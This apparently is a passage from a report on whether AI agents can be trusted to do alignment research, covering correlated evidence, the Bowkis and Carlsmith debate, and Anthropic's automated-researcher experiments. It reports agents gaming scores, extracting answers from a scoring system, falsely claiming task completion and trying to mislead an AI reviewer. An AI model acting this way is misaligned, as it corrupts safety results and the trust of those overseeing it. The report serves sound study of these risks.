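An assessment can fail because an individual result is wrong. For example, an agent might report that a model is honest when the model was honest only because it recognised the test. An assessment can also fail when every result is sound, if whoever combines the results treats them as more independent than they are.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results. Each had an 80% chance of doing so if the agent is honest and a 20% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4 million. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, that the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent will look as good as an honest one. The chance of scheming is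 then about 1 in 81. The ten studies provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and a thousand more based on the same theory would add almost nothing.

The numbers are invented, but developers would face the same problem with real ones, and they wouldn't know the 5% figure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can share a weakness even when no two of them seem related. The weakness can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't do so fail together. A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But if an agent chose the papers, the developer would have to trust its choice.

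### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI to do worse:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are mostly ones that people don't notice.
- **Alien mistakes.** Agents may go wrong in ways that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under study that it is taking a test.
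- **Correlated research.** Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share errors.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce more research than people can review carefully, and an assessment that draws on thousands of papers may hide complicated dependencies.
- **Arguments people can't evaluate.** A method of aligning a system much cleverer than its developers might rest on concepts that no human understands.

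There is already good evidence for some of these. Mathematicians' trouble with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts was largely a problem of volume, and it arose in a field where programs can check proofs. The last reason is speculative, since people can still follow most of what AI researchers do. Alien mistakes may be less of a problem than they sound, because a strange mistake can be easy to notice. Once somebody thinks of the revealing file name, a program can search every project for it.

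The effect of optimisation pressure is the hardest to judge. Bowkis and colleagues mention tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The testers caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The audits of AI agents' papers found errors by comparing the text with logs. Neither check would detect that an agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data, so we know much less about how often that happens.

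### Science without a safe way to fail

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science can make progress without good judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics advanced anyway because people kept testing and revising ideas. Citing the 2015 replication project among other work, they add that this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

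With the aether, 18 years passed between the experiment and the theory, and the delay did no great harm. A developer that releases a new model every few months has less time, and an overoptimistic assessment could cause irreversible harm.

This premise is too strong if it means that alignment researchers get no useful feedback. Developers regularly find that a released model flatters its users or cheats on coding tasks, and they try to correct this in the next one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on systems weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch. The difficulty comes with the first system capable of causing a catastrophe, or of behaving well only while people are watching. The main evidence about how safe it is will then be experience with its predecessors, which may not apply.

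Two approaches might help agents get difficult judgements right the first time. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if the tests don't measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned the wrong thing. The other approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until a person has to judge only one small point. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the small points will still be hard to judge, and that existing methods don't cover how to recombine the answers when their errors are correlated.

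### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

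Carlsmith thinks that people evaluate normal science fairly well, and that much alignment research is normal science. For example, one study found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, and other researchers can repeat and vary that experiment. They can also inspect a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain, and an experiment takes hours instead of months. Companies that want AI to do biology will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, so alignment researchers should benefit from that work.

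How well people evaluate normal science is open to question. About half of SCORE's findings replicated, and fewer than half of those in the cancer biology project did. Carlsmith could reply that a field should be judged by its progress over decades, and that experiments on AI models are much cheaper to repeat than experiments on people or mice. Both points are fair, but many of the effects that Queen and Zou retested on newer language models had largely disappeared. A safety assessment is always about a newer model, so a finding can be correct about the systems researchers tested and still mislead the developer.

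Carlsmith also recognises that some alignment research is conceptual, including part of any safety assessment, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The proposed answer is to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. The plan is sensible, but it helps more with some errors than others. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that an argument overlooks something, but has nothing to check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing.

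The essay distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, which is close to what this report calls process-based trust. People who read a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so they only need to look for honest mistakes. Carlsmith notes that evidence of this intent is harder to get for an AI system, which may have learned to please its evaluators. Reviewers therefore have to examine the research itself more strictly than they would a colleague's.

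Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their titles suggest. He, too, warns that developers who make a critical mistake in a safety assessment might not get to try again. They differ mainly over how much of the work needs judgement that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that depend on such judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine-looking experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them, and that these affect the final assessment.

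### Will readers discount unreliable research?

One reader replied that the institute's paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence. People who know that AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight, as they do with any source they don't fully trust. A million AI-written papers might then persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones would. On this view, the main problem is that automated research achieves much less than its volume suggests.

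Some people will behave this way, and a developer that did so consistently would avoid many mistakes. But discounting each result separately is not enough when the studies could all share the same error. In the example of the ten studies, each reassuring result multiplied the odds that the agent was honest rather than scheming by four. Suppose a cautious reader multiplies them by only 1.2. Ten results then multiply the odds by about 6, which is prudent, but a hundred multiply them by more than 80 million. If the studies share a theory with a 5% chance of being wrong, no number of them should multiply the odds by more than 20. Readers therefore have to limit how much the whole body of research can persuade them, and to set that limit they need to know what the studies have in common.

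People may also fail to discount the new research enough, as the teams with ChatGPT in the Institute for Replication's trial perhaps did when they missed major coding errors. A reader who does give the research little weight keeps their earlier beliefs, so discounting doesn't protect someone who already thought the next system was safe.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested how well AI agents do alignment research when a score measures their success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

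The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Two people adapting older methods are a fairly weak baseline, but the difference is large.

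The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Only a very strict limit on the number of submissions stopped this. Wen and colleagues used the chatbot task for the main result because it was harder to game. But the agents could still submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

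The gains only partly transferred. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a broader task and stricter controls. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. As a form of preregistration, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method before each training run and could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI system checked that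 the code matched the description.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favored the agents, which could learn from each attempt and were judged on the best of roughly 150, while the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

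The methods transferred better this time. The leading ones improved results on all ten tests that the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better on almost every problem. However, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment's check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

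Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported result. But the agents and the reviewer that approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate may be higher.

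The agents also tended to propose similar methods, partly because they had read the same survey of the literature. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95% did. Human researchers follow fashions too, but this similarity is what Bowkis and colleagues would expect from a workforce made of copies of one model.

The paper is a small example of correction. Its earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The current version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and refers only to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. This is an improvement, since fallible people chose the benchmarks.

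### What a score leaves open

Neither experiment does much to settle the dispute, because both sides would have predicted the results. Carlsmith thinks research with a clear score is the easiest kind to automate, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no such score. In Mayo's terms, the experiments were not a severe test of the institute's argument, because the agents would probably have done just as well if the argument were right.

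The methods in the later experiment worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen, which counts against the cruder pessimistic view that agents can only learn to game whatever measure they are given. But the researchers could establish this only because they had other tests to use. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world, and that it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. There is no answer key for whether a model that lies less in these tests would also be honest when it had much more to gain by lying.

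Experiments could provide better evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-specialists judge tasks that normally require a specialist, and measuring whether AI assistance brings their verdicts closer to the specialists'. Agents could also continue research projects whose outcomes became known only after the agents were trained. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a large collection of papers while another team tries to find them with its own AI assistance. Carlsmith proposes several similar experiments. Poor performance by agents and their overseers would give developers a strong reason not to rely on automated safety assessments. Even if they did well, developers would still have to judge whether the result carries over to problems that nobody has solved.
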